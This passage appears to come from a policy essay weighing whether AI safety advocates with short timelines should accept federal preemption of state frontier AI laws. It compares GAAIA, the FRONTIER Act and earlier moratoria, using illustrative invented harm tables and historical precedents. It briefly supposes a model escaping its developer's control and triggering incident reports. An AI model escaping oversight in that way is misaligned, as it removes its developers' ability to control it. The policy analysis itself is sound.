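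That reasoning fits long timelines better than short ones. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in the first year, the country will not have three quiet years to think. The disclosure duties would still be of some use then, because they depend on a company's research spending, not on whether it sells anything. Ball's example is Safe Superintelligence, which plans to release no product until it reaches superintelligence. Leicht broadly agreed with the proposal but thought its safety provisions were too thin to win over safety advocates.

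### Bullock's argument for building federal capacity

Bullock argues that AI could have extremely serious national security implications within the next ten years, "and possibly within the next two". If that happens, serious regulation may be necessary. The federal government would almost certainly have to do the regulating, because it has far more regulatory resources than any state and because no state can realistically run a complex national security project. A government cannot build the necessary competence in days or even months, so Congress should start as soon as possible.

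Bullock used this argument against critics who thought GAAIA's safety rules would add little to state law, and he credited Leicht with making the same point about federal capacity.

The argument depends more on uncertainty about timing than on a short timeline. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, the longer essay behind it, assume only a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. In a summary published that July, Bullock (2026) extended the period to "15 years or so". If dangerous AI is ten years away, though, Congress probably has time to negotiate for another year. If it is two years away and capacity takes several years to build, the government would be only partly ready even if a law passed today. The case for hurrying is strongest somewhere in between, when a year's delay would determine whether a competent regulator exists in time.

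Illinois's audit law shows why Bullock doubts that states can do the job. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors have an incentive to compete by being undemanding. The law requires them to follow generally accepted standards, but it gives no state agency explicit power to write rules about conflicts of interest or to revoke a bad auditor's licence. GAAIA would give CAISI both powers. There is also some historical support for a federal role, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress has sometimes preempted state laws on emerging technology to draw on federal expertise, especially in national security.

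But the federal government has little AI expertise itself. CNAS (November 2025), a national security think tank, reported that a handful of companies held most of the technical knowledge about advanced AI and that the government was trying to catch up. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's gutting of agencies undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI risks. The Department of Commerce would run the new regime, and Bullock himself notes that its Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

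Bullock replies that even a badly run programme would leave the "statutory bones" of a good one, which officials who took the danger more seriously could later build on. He points out that Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities that Anthropic announced in April 2026, had already changed minds in the administration. His reply is reasonable on a ten-year timeline, but on a two-year timeline the officials who first hold the powers may be the only ones who can use them in time. The outcome would then depend on whether another warning changes their minds.

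Building capacity does not require preemption either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no statute sets out CAISI's current responsibilities, which include managing voluntary testing agreements with developers. Congress could write them into law and fund them without touching any state law. An employee of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for both federal and state safety laws, cited the same urgency in Fortune (2026) when calling for a federal framework. The case for accepting preemption therefore depends on the votes in Congress. If enough members will support a safety law only when it limits the states, advocates must accept some limits or go without the law. Bullock's five steps do not establish whether this is the case.

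Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on preparation. They argue that even if a measure had a 95 percent chance of being useless, the remaining 5 percent would justify the money. That reasoning applies to money, which Congress can always appropriate again. Giving up state powers is different because it removes one of the ways a country could respond to a surprise. Bullock's summary lists avoiding "premature and overbroad preemption" among the ways to keep options open.

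### Would the law be working in time?

In its comments on a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned of a gap between the end of the state laws and the start of a working federal system. Preemption could take effect quickly, but the framework relied on tests for loss of control, measures of recursive self-improvement and a supply of certified assessors, none of which yet existed.

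A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose dangerous AI would do 100 units of harm without any law. State laws prevent 3 units. An imperfect federal law prevents 10 once it is working, but it blocks the state laws from the day the president signs it. Waiting gives a 50 percent chance of a better federal law that would prevent 20 units, and otherwise leaves the state laws in place. If dangerous AI arrives after that better law would be working, waiting therefore prevents 11.5 units on average. In each row below, there is a 20 percent chance that dangerous AI never arrives.

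| Timeline | Arrives before the early law works | Arrives before a later law could work | Arrives after that | Units prevented by accepting now | Units prevented by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0% | 10% | 70% | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Short | 10% | 40% | 30% | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Very short | 70% | 5% | 5% | 1.0 | 2.8 |

With the short timeline, accepting now prevents 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 7 units. The early law does better because dangerous AI is most likely to arrive when that law is working and the alternative would not be. With the very short timeline, the early law mostly comes too late, and its main effect is to stop the state laws from applying.

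Congress could avoid much of this by leaving state laws in force until the matching federal duties begin. Accepting now would then prevent 3.1 units on the very short timeline, slightly more than waiting would. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power, available from the day of enactment, would also narrow the gap if the Secretary of Commerce were willing to use it.

An imperfect law is also easier to accept if Congress can fix it later, but Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory systems are hard to change once they are in place. Their example is SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1, one of the best reasoning models of the time. A regulator could have updated the bill's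 definition much faster than a legislature. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, because its regulator may raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

### What published safety plans can do in a year

Publishing a safety plan makes a model safer only if someone reads the plan, finds a weakness and persuades the company or the government to act. If dangerous capabilities arrive within a year, there may be time to do this only once, or not at all. The FRONTIER Act's safety frameworks would not be due until a year after enactment.

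Companies can also comply without revealing much. Bullock says that xAI met California's requirements with a bare-bones framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), an advocacy group, argues that without independent government checks, frontier safety depends on promises that developers write for themselves. It wants the government to test models and inspect safety practices from the outset.

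Bullock answers that federal regulators could set a minimum quality for the documents and auditors could check whether the plans were adequate. This would improve on state law, but the system would take longer to start working because it would need rulemaking and audits first.

Winter and Bullock have a better reply for short timelines, which is that transparency and reporting help officials learn to handle sensitive information before an emergency, and a government that knows more can respond less heavy-handedly. Confidential reports can include details that would be dangerous to publish. They argue that most states lack the staff to protect or use such reports, but that state publication rules are a decent substitute for federal ones. The Biden administration proposed a federal reporting rule that would have required about five companies to send an email every few months, but it never took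 effect.

So the objection is strong against a law that only requires companies to publish plans, which is close to what Ball proposes. The objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act's incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use. A report that a model has escaped its developer's control could lead to action the same week, if the government had the staff to understand it and the power to respond.

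### Acting without a statute: the Fable 5 export controls

In June 2026 the federal government stopped the release of a frontier model without any new law. Companies with early access to Mythos had alarmed officials by warning that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. An executive order in early June set up a voluntary process for checking models before release. On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing and complained of a "slow and rickety policy apparatus", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

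Two days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5, a public model in the same class as Mythos. Bullock says this amounted to an order to withdraw the model from the public. The government also held back OpenAI's latest model over similar fears. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) recount in *The Next Mythos Moments* that the government lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June.

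The executive branch acted within days and left state laws alone, while the FRONTIER Act would take months or years to come fully into force. This weakens the claim that only a new statute can protect the public in time. If the danger is close enough, the fastest protection may not involve trading state laws for a federal one.

Bullock draws the opposite lesson. He thinks the government was caught by surprise and used powers not designed for AI, on doubtful legal grounds and without due process for Anthropic. Anthropic claimed that the vulnerability behind the order was common to many openly available models. The think tank AEI argues that each improvised intervention sets a precedent, which can either lead toward a predictable process or make the next decision more arbitrary.

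The order also dealt with public access, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use only internally. To act on those risks, the government would first have to know about them. A developer that found its next model could help design a biological weapon might hesitate to tell an administration that had just shut down a competitor's product. Mandatory reporting would remove that choice for developers that obeyed the law.

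The FRONTIER Act's emergency power, which also covers internal use, would replace this sort of improvisation. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, describes the power as unique to the bill. ARI wants a similar power, with prompt review by the courts. But the bill would also rule out other federal ways of doing the same thing, so an administration that wanted to act quickly would have a firmer legal basis but less freedom to improvise.

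Emergency orders, under any statute, work best when a short delay is enough. Mythos was a fairly easy case because a few weeks gave software companies time to find and repair weaknesses. Vaccines and stocks of protective equipment take much longer. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore want the executive branch to start preparing before Congress acts, by hiring technical staff, expanding CAISI's testing and building defences against biological attack. They warn that the risks could unfold well before any law is working. Leicht's position has changed somewhat since autumn 2025. He still expects that Congress will have to provide money, hiring powers and reporting rules, but he no longer thinks the government can wait for a deal before it starts preparing.

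## The argument that short timelines favour keeping states free to act

Despite his urgency about federal capacity, Bullock concluded that GAAIA as drafted would do more harm than good, mainly because of what it would stop states from doing over the next few years. The case for keeping states free has four steps:

1. AI is advancing so quickly that rules written in 2026 will soon be inadequate.
2. States pass AI laws more readily than Congress does.
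3. Congress will not quickly update a federal law once it has passed one.
4. Preemption would therefore block the likeliest source of new rules in the years when the country most needs them.

Someone can accept this argument and still think poorly of existing state laws, because the argument is about laws that nobody has written yet.

### Bullock and the state laws of 2027 to 2029

Bullock would trade the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois for robust federal rules on the same subjects. He thinks states would give up much more than that under GAAIA, because its three-year block would also cover laws they would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He sees the three existing statutes as a foundation for later ones. As models improve, he expects their risks to grow and become harder to deny, and he expects legislatures to pass laws that were politically unrealistic in 2026.

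He bases this view on the same assumption that leads him to want federal capacity, which is that AI could become a very serious national security matter within ten years and possibly two. If so, any rules Congress writes now will soon have to govern systems that nobody has seen yet. Winter and Bullock also assume deep uncertainty about what transformative AI will be able to do and which risks it will bring. Trained staff and good information would be useful in almost any case, but a block on state laws helps only if Congress correctly guesses in advance which rules the country can do without.

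The strength of the argument depends on when the danger appears. If AI progress stalled, legislatures would have little new to respond to, and blocking state laws would do little harm. If dangerous AI arrived in 2027, most of the laws Bullock has in mind would come too late. States' freedom to act is most useful if the danger builds up over several years in ways that legislators can see. An early federal law would also be most useful in roughly that case, so we can't decide which matters more from a forecast alone.

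Bullock also warns that passing GAAIA might lock in a good but inadequate 2026 framework "indefinitely". The block on state laws would end after three years, but Congress might extend it or leave its own rules unchanged for much longer. Even without an extension, three years could cover the whole period that matters for someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If AGI is instead expected around 2050, states would regain their powers about two decades earlier, and "indefinitely" is too strong unless Congress renews the block.

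A reply to Bullock, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, disputes how many state laws GAAIA would affect. It points out that the draft covers laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", and that Bullock often leaves out the word "model". Few companies train frontier models, but many build products on them, and most state AI laws regulate the products. A chatbot company can usually protect children with filters, account settings or human review, without retraining a model.

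Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a California ban on certain meat sales because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which states had no power to do. A chatbot law that companies could satisfy only by retraining their models might be preempted for the same reason.

The reply makes a good case that many consumer laws would survive. It does much less to reassure people worried about catastrophe because, even on its account, GAAIA would block state frontier safety laws. For example, the draft would block a 2028 state law on how companies must test a model before release.

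### Fiefia's "lifetime in AI"

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and now a state senator-elect, made a shorter version of the argument at the December 2026 panel. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, according to Keith, who reports that he was criticising a three-year provision in the "Frontier AI Act". But the three-year limit is GAAIA's, and the FRONTIER Act's block has no end date. In June, Fiefia and other state lawmakers had signed a letter against GAAIA's version. The letter had 203 signatures from 42 states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

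Fiefia gave no date for transformative AI. His remark is about how fast the technology changes. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could agree with it, since new kinds of fraud might still appear every year.

At the same panel, Fiefia said that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over matters such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. This division gives most of frontier safety to Congress, so his argument supports narrow preemption more than a permanent role for states in preventing catastrophe.

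Fiefia's own bill goes further. HB 286, Utah's proposed AI Transparency Act, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. He plans to reintroduce it in the coming session. He told the panel that states had stepped in because Congress had not, and the bill is consistent with his remark if states are filling in until Congress acts. On that view, a state should keep its frontier rules until a federal replacement is working, and then give them up.

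### How quickly states can act

Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Winter and Bullock infer from this that Congress would be unlikely to reverse a broad preemption law, or to follow one soon with substantial new AI rules. The states enacted more than a hundred AI laws in 2025 alone, but most place no requirements on companies. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* cites a survey by the Institute for Family Studies that found 276 AI-related state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, of which only 33 regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. Many of the others funded research, set up task forces or confirmed that existing bans on child pornography cover AI-generated images.

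Frontier safety laws are rarer still, though they have come quickly. California's SB 53 took effect about 15 months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Fu and Phillips-Robins counted three states considering bills on the most advanced models in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (September 2025). By the end of that year, California and New York had enacted such laws, and Illinois followed in 2026.

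A state seems to take between one and two years to go from drafting a bill to having an enforceable law. That is not obviously faster than the FRONTIER Act, under which safety frameworks would be due a year after the president signed it. The states' advantage is that they do pass laws. Fiefia told the panel he was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Butler did not expect a signed bill in that time either.

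States can also be slow to act because most legislatures meet for only part of the year. If a danger emerges in July, lawmakers may have to wait until January to respond unless the governor calls a special session. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, called one in August 2025 to consider changes to the state's AI Act, a 2024 law largely about discrimination by automated systems. Lawmakers could not agree on revisions and postponed the law instead.

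The November 2026 elections gave Democrats full control of six more states, which may speed up state action. Lau and colleagues think states may now move faster than Congress. But they report that many Democratic candidates promised action on data centres and digital surveillance, which would do little about catastrophic risk.

Even without a preemption law, the federal government can also stop a state from acting. Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill unfixable. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate.

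Colorado gave way even faster. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the state's AI Act, and the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side two weeks later. The state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement that same day, and the court blocked enforcement three days later, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). On 14 May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits themselves, Polis signed a weaker replacement, Broadband Breakfast reported. The original act, due to take effect on 30 June, never did.

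This pressure sometimes fails. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, after the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked him to veto it, Broadband Breakfast reported. But Utah and Colorado show that the freedom that states would give up in a bargain is worth less in practice than it appears, at least while a hostile administration is in office.

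### Whether states could require more than disclosure

If states only pass more disclosure laws, their speed adds little, because everyone can already read what one state's law makes developers publish. The argument depends on states going further, and so far they have mostly backed away from doing so, as California did with SB 1047. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe a 2025 version of New York's bill that would have barred the release of models posing an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents, but the frontier laws states have enacted mainly require disclosure.

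States have moved somewhat in the direction Bullock predicts. Illinois went beyond California by making outside audits mandatory. Fiefia said Utah lawmakers were considering the same step and looking for ways to avoid conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

Enforcing a technical rule is harder than passing one. Bullock thinks that Illinois at its best has only a small fraction of the capacity for complex interstate regulation that the federal government has at its worst. The RAISE Act gave New York's Department of Financial Services some power to write rules, but he doubts that a state financial agency could supervise Californian software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. He expects the next rules to come from governments that he considers badly equipped to enforce them.

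Some useful rules need very little technical capacity, unlike a licensing system that tested every new model. Winter and Bullock note that SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risk. California could extend it to everyone at a frontier developer without hiring any AI experts.

The Constitution also lets courts strike down a state law that burdens trade between states too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* warns that even a law on how people use AI raises this problem if companies can comply only by changing how they build their systems. A requirement to redesign a model would be more vulnerable to a challenge than a requirement to publish a report. But states sometimes win these cases, as California did in 2023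 when the Supreme Court upheld its ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the affected farms were in other states.

The earlier made-up example can be adapted to estimate how strong future state laws would have to be. It assumed that state laws would stay at their present strength and prevent 3 of 100 units of harm, while an imperfect federal law would prevent 10. Suppose instead that states left alone would strengthen their laws to prevent 7 units, in time for any dangerous AI that arrives after the early federal law would have started working. Everything else stays the same, including the 50 percent chance that waiting brings a better federal law.

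| Timeline | Units prevented by accepting now | By waiting, if state laws stay at 3 | By waiting, if state laws rise to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 8.0 | 8.4 | 10.2 |
| Short | 7.0 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| Very short | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

With the short timeline, waiting now prevents 0.1 × 3 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.3 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 7) = 7.15 units, slightly more than accepting does. To break even, state laws would have to prevent about 6.7 units, a little more than twice what they prevent today. With the very short timeline, stronger state laws add only 0.3 units, because they usually come too late.

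These numbers are invented, but they show what someone with a short timeline needs to believe to refuse the trade on Bullock's grounds. That person must believe that further state laws would prevent much more harm than the current ones do and would be in force within a few years.

### One large state might be enough

The argument holds even if few states can legislate well. Models are expensive to train but relatively cheap to supply to each extra customer, so a developer has little reason to make a separate one for each state. Fu and Phillips-Robins therefore treat model development as a national market. If California required a safety measure during training, users in Ohio would probably benefit.

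Car pollution is the best-known precedent. In the early 1960s California responded to smog over Los Angeles with the country's first limits on vehicle emissions. Carmakers opposed the limits, and once they had lost, they argued that California was a special case. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own rules. In 1965 Congress authorized the executive branch to set federal standards, and in 1967 it overrode state rules but allowed California to seek waivers. Manufacturers had found that they could manage with two standards but not more.

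AI laws with light requirements have spread in a similar way. New York and Illinois adopted much the same design as California's SB 53, and Bullock says some of GAAIA's transparency provisions come almost word for word from it. No other state adopted Colorado's heavier law. Virginia's governor vetoed a comparable bill in 2025, and Texas cut its version down before passing it. So a large state can influence national practice, but it is less clear that it could do so with a rule expensive enough to change how companies build models.

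Congress might also override a costly state rule. Vermont passed a law in 2014 that required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a law that barred state labelling rules and replaced them with a far weaker federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins take this as evidence that Congress can step in quickly when a state imposes unacceptable costs on a national industry.

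The Vermont case is weak evidence of whether Congress could respond as quickly to a dangerous technology. Food companies wanted the federal law, legislators had two years' notice, and experts broadly agreed that the labelled foods carried no additional risk. A state that passed a demanding AI law in 2028 might face the same industry pressure without the same delay.

### State laws as pressure on Congress

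Nutrition labels are a more encouraging precedent for anyone who wants a strong federal law. In the late 1980s many states were considering their own labelling bills, and food manufacturers asked Congress to preempt them. State leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Congress wrote tough rules and let the states enforce them but not change them. The George H. W. Bush administration, initially sceptical, came to support the idea.

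Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that federal regulation is most likely when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule. The best moment for it seems to be after conflicting state laws start to multiply but before they are well established. In September 2025 they did not think AI had reached that point. They thought the case for federal rules was strongest for model development, especially its national security risks, but that state experiments with transparency might stay valuable for a while.

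On this account, a good federal law is more likely while states are free to act, so accepting preemption too early is risky. A company already protected from new state rules has less reason to support a stronger federal law later, and safety advocates would have to seek that law without their main bargaining chip. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) similarly argued that preemption with no federal rules attached would weaken Congress's incentive to trade preemption for real policy.

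He also argues that the United States has always divided authority over an important new technology through years of back and forth. Electricity reached American homes in the 1880s. Cities regulated it first, then states from 1907, and Congress put interstate wholesale sales under federal regulation in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on them. In aviation, Congress created a federal regulator for the national airspace in 1958 but did not bar state rules on airline fares and routes until 1978, and it left states free to regulate matters such as damaged luggage and zoning around airports.

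These examples support letting both levels of government act and revisiting the boundary later. But they also give reason to worry about speed, since each adjustment took years and some took decades. Bullock wrote in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not yet been released three years earlier. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, there may be time for only one round of state laws and one federal response, or perhaps just one of the two.

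### Bad rules are hard to remove too

The claim that Congress will not update its own law applies most strongly to the statute itself, as opposed to the rules made under it. Under both GAAIA and the FRONTIER Act, a federal regulator could tighten many requirements without a new vote in Congress, such as the minimum contents of safety frameworks and the conditions for auditors' licences. But it could not give itself powers that Congress had left out. Bullock doubts, for example, that CAISI could use its general rulemaking power under GAAIA to make a developer act on an auditor's findings, because courts have become sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. If a new kind of danger called for a new kind of duty, Congress would probably have to create that duty.

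Winter and Bullock would prefer Congress to wait to see which state laws prove needlessly burdensome and then preempt those. They admit that this will be hard to do when Congress passes so few bills. If Congress is too slow to improve a federal law, it may also be too slow to preempt a harmful state one. Bullock concedes in *AI Federalism* that regulating a new technology too early can lock in bad rules, and that this risk strengthens the case for early preemption.

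A hasty state law could do damage even if it never took effect. Colorado's AI Act generated considerable support for broad federal preemption before it had taken effect. A poorly drafted frontier law could do the same, and other states could lose the freedom to pass better ones.

A bad state law is still easier to fix than the absence of a needed one. Companies harmed by a bad law have lawyers and lobbyists who can go to court, to the legislature or to Congress, and in Colorado they got a replacement within weeks of suing. When a needed law is missing, the people it would have protected may not find out until after an accident. This favours keeping states free to act, though less so on a very short timeline, when a developer's safety staff might spend the few months that matter complying with a useless rule.

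## How the length and form of preemption change the answer

A block on state AI laws does the most harm if it is still in effect when a state would otherwise have a useful law. The harm depends on how long the block lasts and which laws it covers. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ greatly on both, so someone with short AI timelines could sensibly accept one and refuse another.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | For how long | Federal duties in return |
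|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all laws that restrict AI | Ten years | None |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, 2025 | Most of the same laws | Five years | None |
| GAAIA, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Three years, unless renewed | Yes, for the same three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | No end date | Yes, with no end date |
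| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | Full text not released | Yes |

Ceiling preemption stops states from going beyond the federal rule, while floor preemption displaces weaker state laws and lets stricter ones stand. Of the five proposals, only Trahan's outline uses floor preemption.

### Ten years, and Amodei's objection

The House version of the 2025 moratorium applied nationwide but exempted criminal laws. Senator Ted Cruz's version was nearly identical but left out the exemption. Both would have stopped states from passing or enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI, while allowing laws that "facilitate" it. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) argued that nobody could have applied this distinction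 consistently. A testing standard, for example, restricts developers but may also make hospitals more willing to buy their products.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic criticized the ten-year version in a New York Times essay in June 2025. He understood the wish to avoid a patchwork of inconsistent laws, but called ten years "far too blunt an instrument" (The Hill, *Anthropic CEO*). He thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and said that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (Fortune, 2025).

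He also objected that the moratorium would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop", Quartz reported. He wanted Congress and the White House to create a national transparency standard. Until they did, states could pass narrow disclosure laws designed to give way to it, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* (2025).

GAAIA addresses the complaint about the missing federal plan much better than the complaint about the length of preemption. If AI could change the world within two years, it could do so before a three-year block on state laws ended. The outcome would then depend on whether the federal rules were good enough for the AI that had arrived.

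Amodei's view of what regulation was sufficient changed within a year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that transparency had been the right approach while the risks were still vague, but he now wanted mandatory testing by outsiders and a government power to block unsafe models. If Congress had adopted his 2025 standard along with a long ban on stronger state laws, no state could have acted on his 2026 proposal.

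Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn offered a five-year version before the Senate removed the moratorium. Blackburn then turned against it because she wanted states to be able to protect people until Congress passed laws on children's safety and privacy online. Alvarez thought even five years would be dangerous without basic federal safeguards. She pointed out that large language models had not existed ten years before she wrote.

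Cutting the block on state laws from ten years to five would have helped someone with a short timeline less than it sounds. Under Halstead's August forecast, which assumes no deliberate slowdown, there was about a 60 percent chance that an automated coder would arrive during a five-year block starting in mid-2025. A ten-year block would have raised that chance only to about 80 percent.

### What GAAIA would block for three years

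GAAIA's preemption clause is in section 121 of the draft, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it as covering state laws "related to AI development". This is a natural paraphrase of the draft's "specifically regulating", but courts would read it more broadly.

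Bullock explains that a clause covering laws "relating to" AI would preempt any state law with a connection to the subject. The federal spam law preempts only state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so a court can mostly rely on the state law's text. He places GAAIA's phrase between these two in breadth. No existing preemption law uses that phrase, so nobody can be sure how courts would read it.

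The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including setting training objectives, training the model, testing it and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. These are most of the steps worth regulating for catastrophic risk. States could still regulate a model after its release, but by then a model that helps design weapons may already have done its damage. Depending on how courts read "deployment", a model that a company used only internally might still count as in development, which would prevent states from regulating it for as long as preemption lasted.

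The block would also cover laws that have little to do with catastrophe. Saxena reports that Trahan's office named California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of SB 942, on watermarks for AI-generated content. Bullock adds a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. The 203 state lawmakers who signed the June letter warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court, according to Broadband Breakfast.

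This breadth matters even to people who care only about catastrophe, because it gives child safety groups a reason to fight a bill that offers them nothing. Bullock would accept a narrower exchange of state frontier laws for federal ones, which he calls one-to-one preemption. He thinks an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support GAAIA, or at least stop opposing it, if it clearly did only that.

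### When the federal duties expire too

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. Under GAAIA, both the block on state laws and the federal transparency and audit duties would end after three years, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. If Congress did nothing, states could regulate again, and developers would no longer be bound by the main federal duties.

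The old state laws would probably come back into effect once preemption ended. Preemption makes a state law unenforceable but does not repeal it, so California could enforce SB 53 again unless it had changed the law in the meantime. But state rules from 2026 would then apply to the AI of 2030. A state that wanted stronger rules would have to start drafting a bill or, at best, pass one it had prepared while it waited.

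A short sunset also leaves the federal system little time to work. If the first licensed audit under GAAIA came after 18 months, as it might under the FRONTIER Act, the auditors would have only 18 more months before their legal role ended. A firm deciding whether to hire scarce AI experts for this work would have to guess whether Congress would renew the law.

If preemption and the federal duties expire together, whether Congress would renew them depends on what each side expects to happen otherwise. If developers expected demanding laws from California and New York after a lapse, they would have a strong reason to support renewal and might accept tougher federal duties to get it. If they expected states to do little, they might prefer to let everything end. Safety advocates would have the opposite incentives. A double sunset therefore gives them the most bargaining power when they think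 states are ready to act, and much less when they are relying on the federal duties.

Congress usually doesn't act, but it can also make temporary preemption permanent. Supporters of a block on state AI laws often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act. Alvarez contrasts it with the 2025 moratorium because the act was narrow and had a sunset. The 1998 act barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, and Congress extended the ban several times before making it permanent in 2016. Renewal was simpler because the act had no federal duties attached, but its history shows why Bullock does not treat three years as a firm limit.

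Congress could make the preemption of state laws temporary but the federal rules permanent, as Ball proposed. Safety advocates would then keep the federal rules even if Congress did nothing more, while developers would have to win a new vote to extend the preemption.

A court ruling could also leave the block on state laws in force without the federal disclosure duties. Developers might challenge those duties as compelled speech under the First Amendment. If they won, the block could survive, because courts usually try to preserve the rest of a statute and neither GAAIA nor the FRONTIER Act makes the block depend on the duties. Adding one sentence to the bill to make that link could prevent this.

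### Section 9(b) has no end date

The FRONTIER Act comes close to Bullock's one-to-one exchange, but its block on state laws is permanent. News reports, including Keith's, have been confusing on this point. Saxena described a renewable three-year block right after mentioning the FRONTIER Act, but that block seems to belong to GAAIA, because Saxena placed it in "Title I" and only GAAIA is divided into titles.

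In the bill text that the U.S. House of Representatives published, the whole preemption clause is in Section 9, which has no expiry date, renewal procedure or delayed start. The July summary of the bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), doesn't mention a sunset either. Congress could still repeal or amend the clause, but only by passing another law.

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: outside audits, incident reporting to government, and disclosure of information about catastrophic risk.

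The word "new" in the clause is ambiguous. If it means obligations created after the federal law, California, New York and Illinois could keep their frontier laws but not strengthen them. If it means obligations that go beyond the federal ones, those states would also lose parts of their existing laws. Rep. Lori Trahan's staff wrote that the clause is aimed at closely related state laws and gave those three states' laws as examples, which favours the second reading. On that reading, the block would begin on the day the president signed the bill, a year before developers had to publish federal safety frameworks.

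The clause covers less than GAAIA's in one important respect. Its three areas include only information about a model and checks on that information, not direct rules about what a developer must build or must not release. It therefore seems to let a state require a shutdown mechanism, as SB 1047 would have done, or bar the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. GAAIA would block both kinds of law for three years because both regulate development.

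Such a law would be hard to enforce because the state could not make the developer disclose its test results, hire an auditor or obtain a certificate before release. The state might still learn something from the federal incident reports and risk summaries shared with its attorney general. Developers would also argue that the state law obstructs the federal scheme, and a court might agree and strike the state law down under ordinary conflict preemption.

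Even so, someone counting on states to pass direct safety requirements could lose less under the permanent block than under the three-year one. Someone who expects states to build on Illinois's audits would lose more under the permanent block, because section 9(b) would prevent that indefinitely.

State whistleblower laws also appear to fall outside the three areas, so they could partly make up for the federal bill's failure to address whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised this omission in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill's narrower preemption in a statement published by Capitol Releases, but she still wanted changes.

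The clause may also be too broad in one respect. The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, so its bans on state disclosure and audit rules mostly concern those models. But its ban on state incident-reporting rules covers safety incidents involving any "AI model". A company that trained a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations would not have to report incidents under the federal law, and a state apparently could not require it to.

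### A floor for stricter state laws

Trahan's outline of 19 November would turn section 9(b) into a floor that leaves in place state laws more protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

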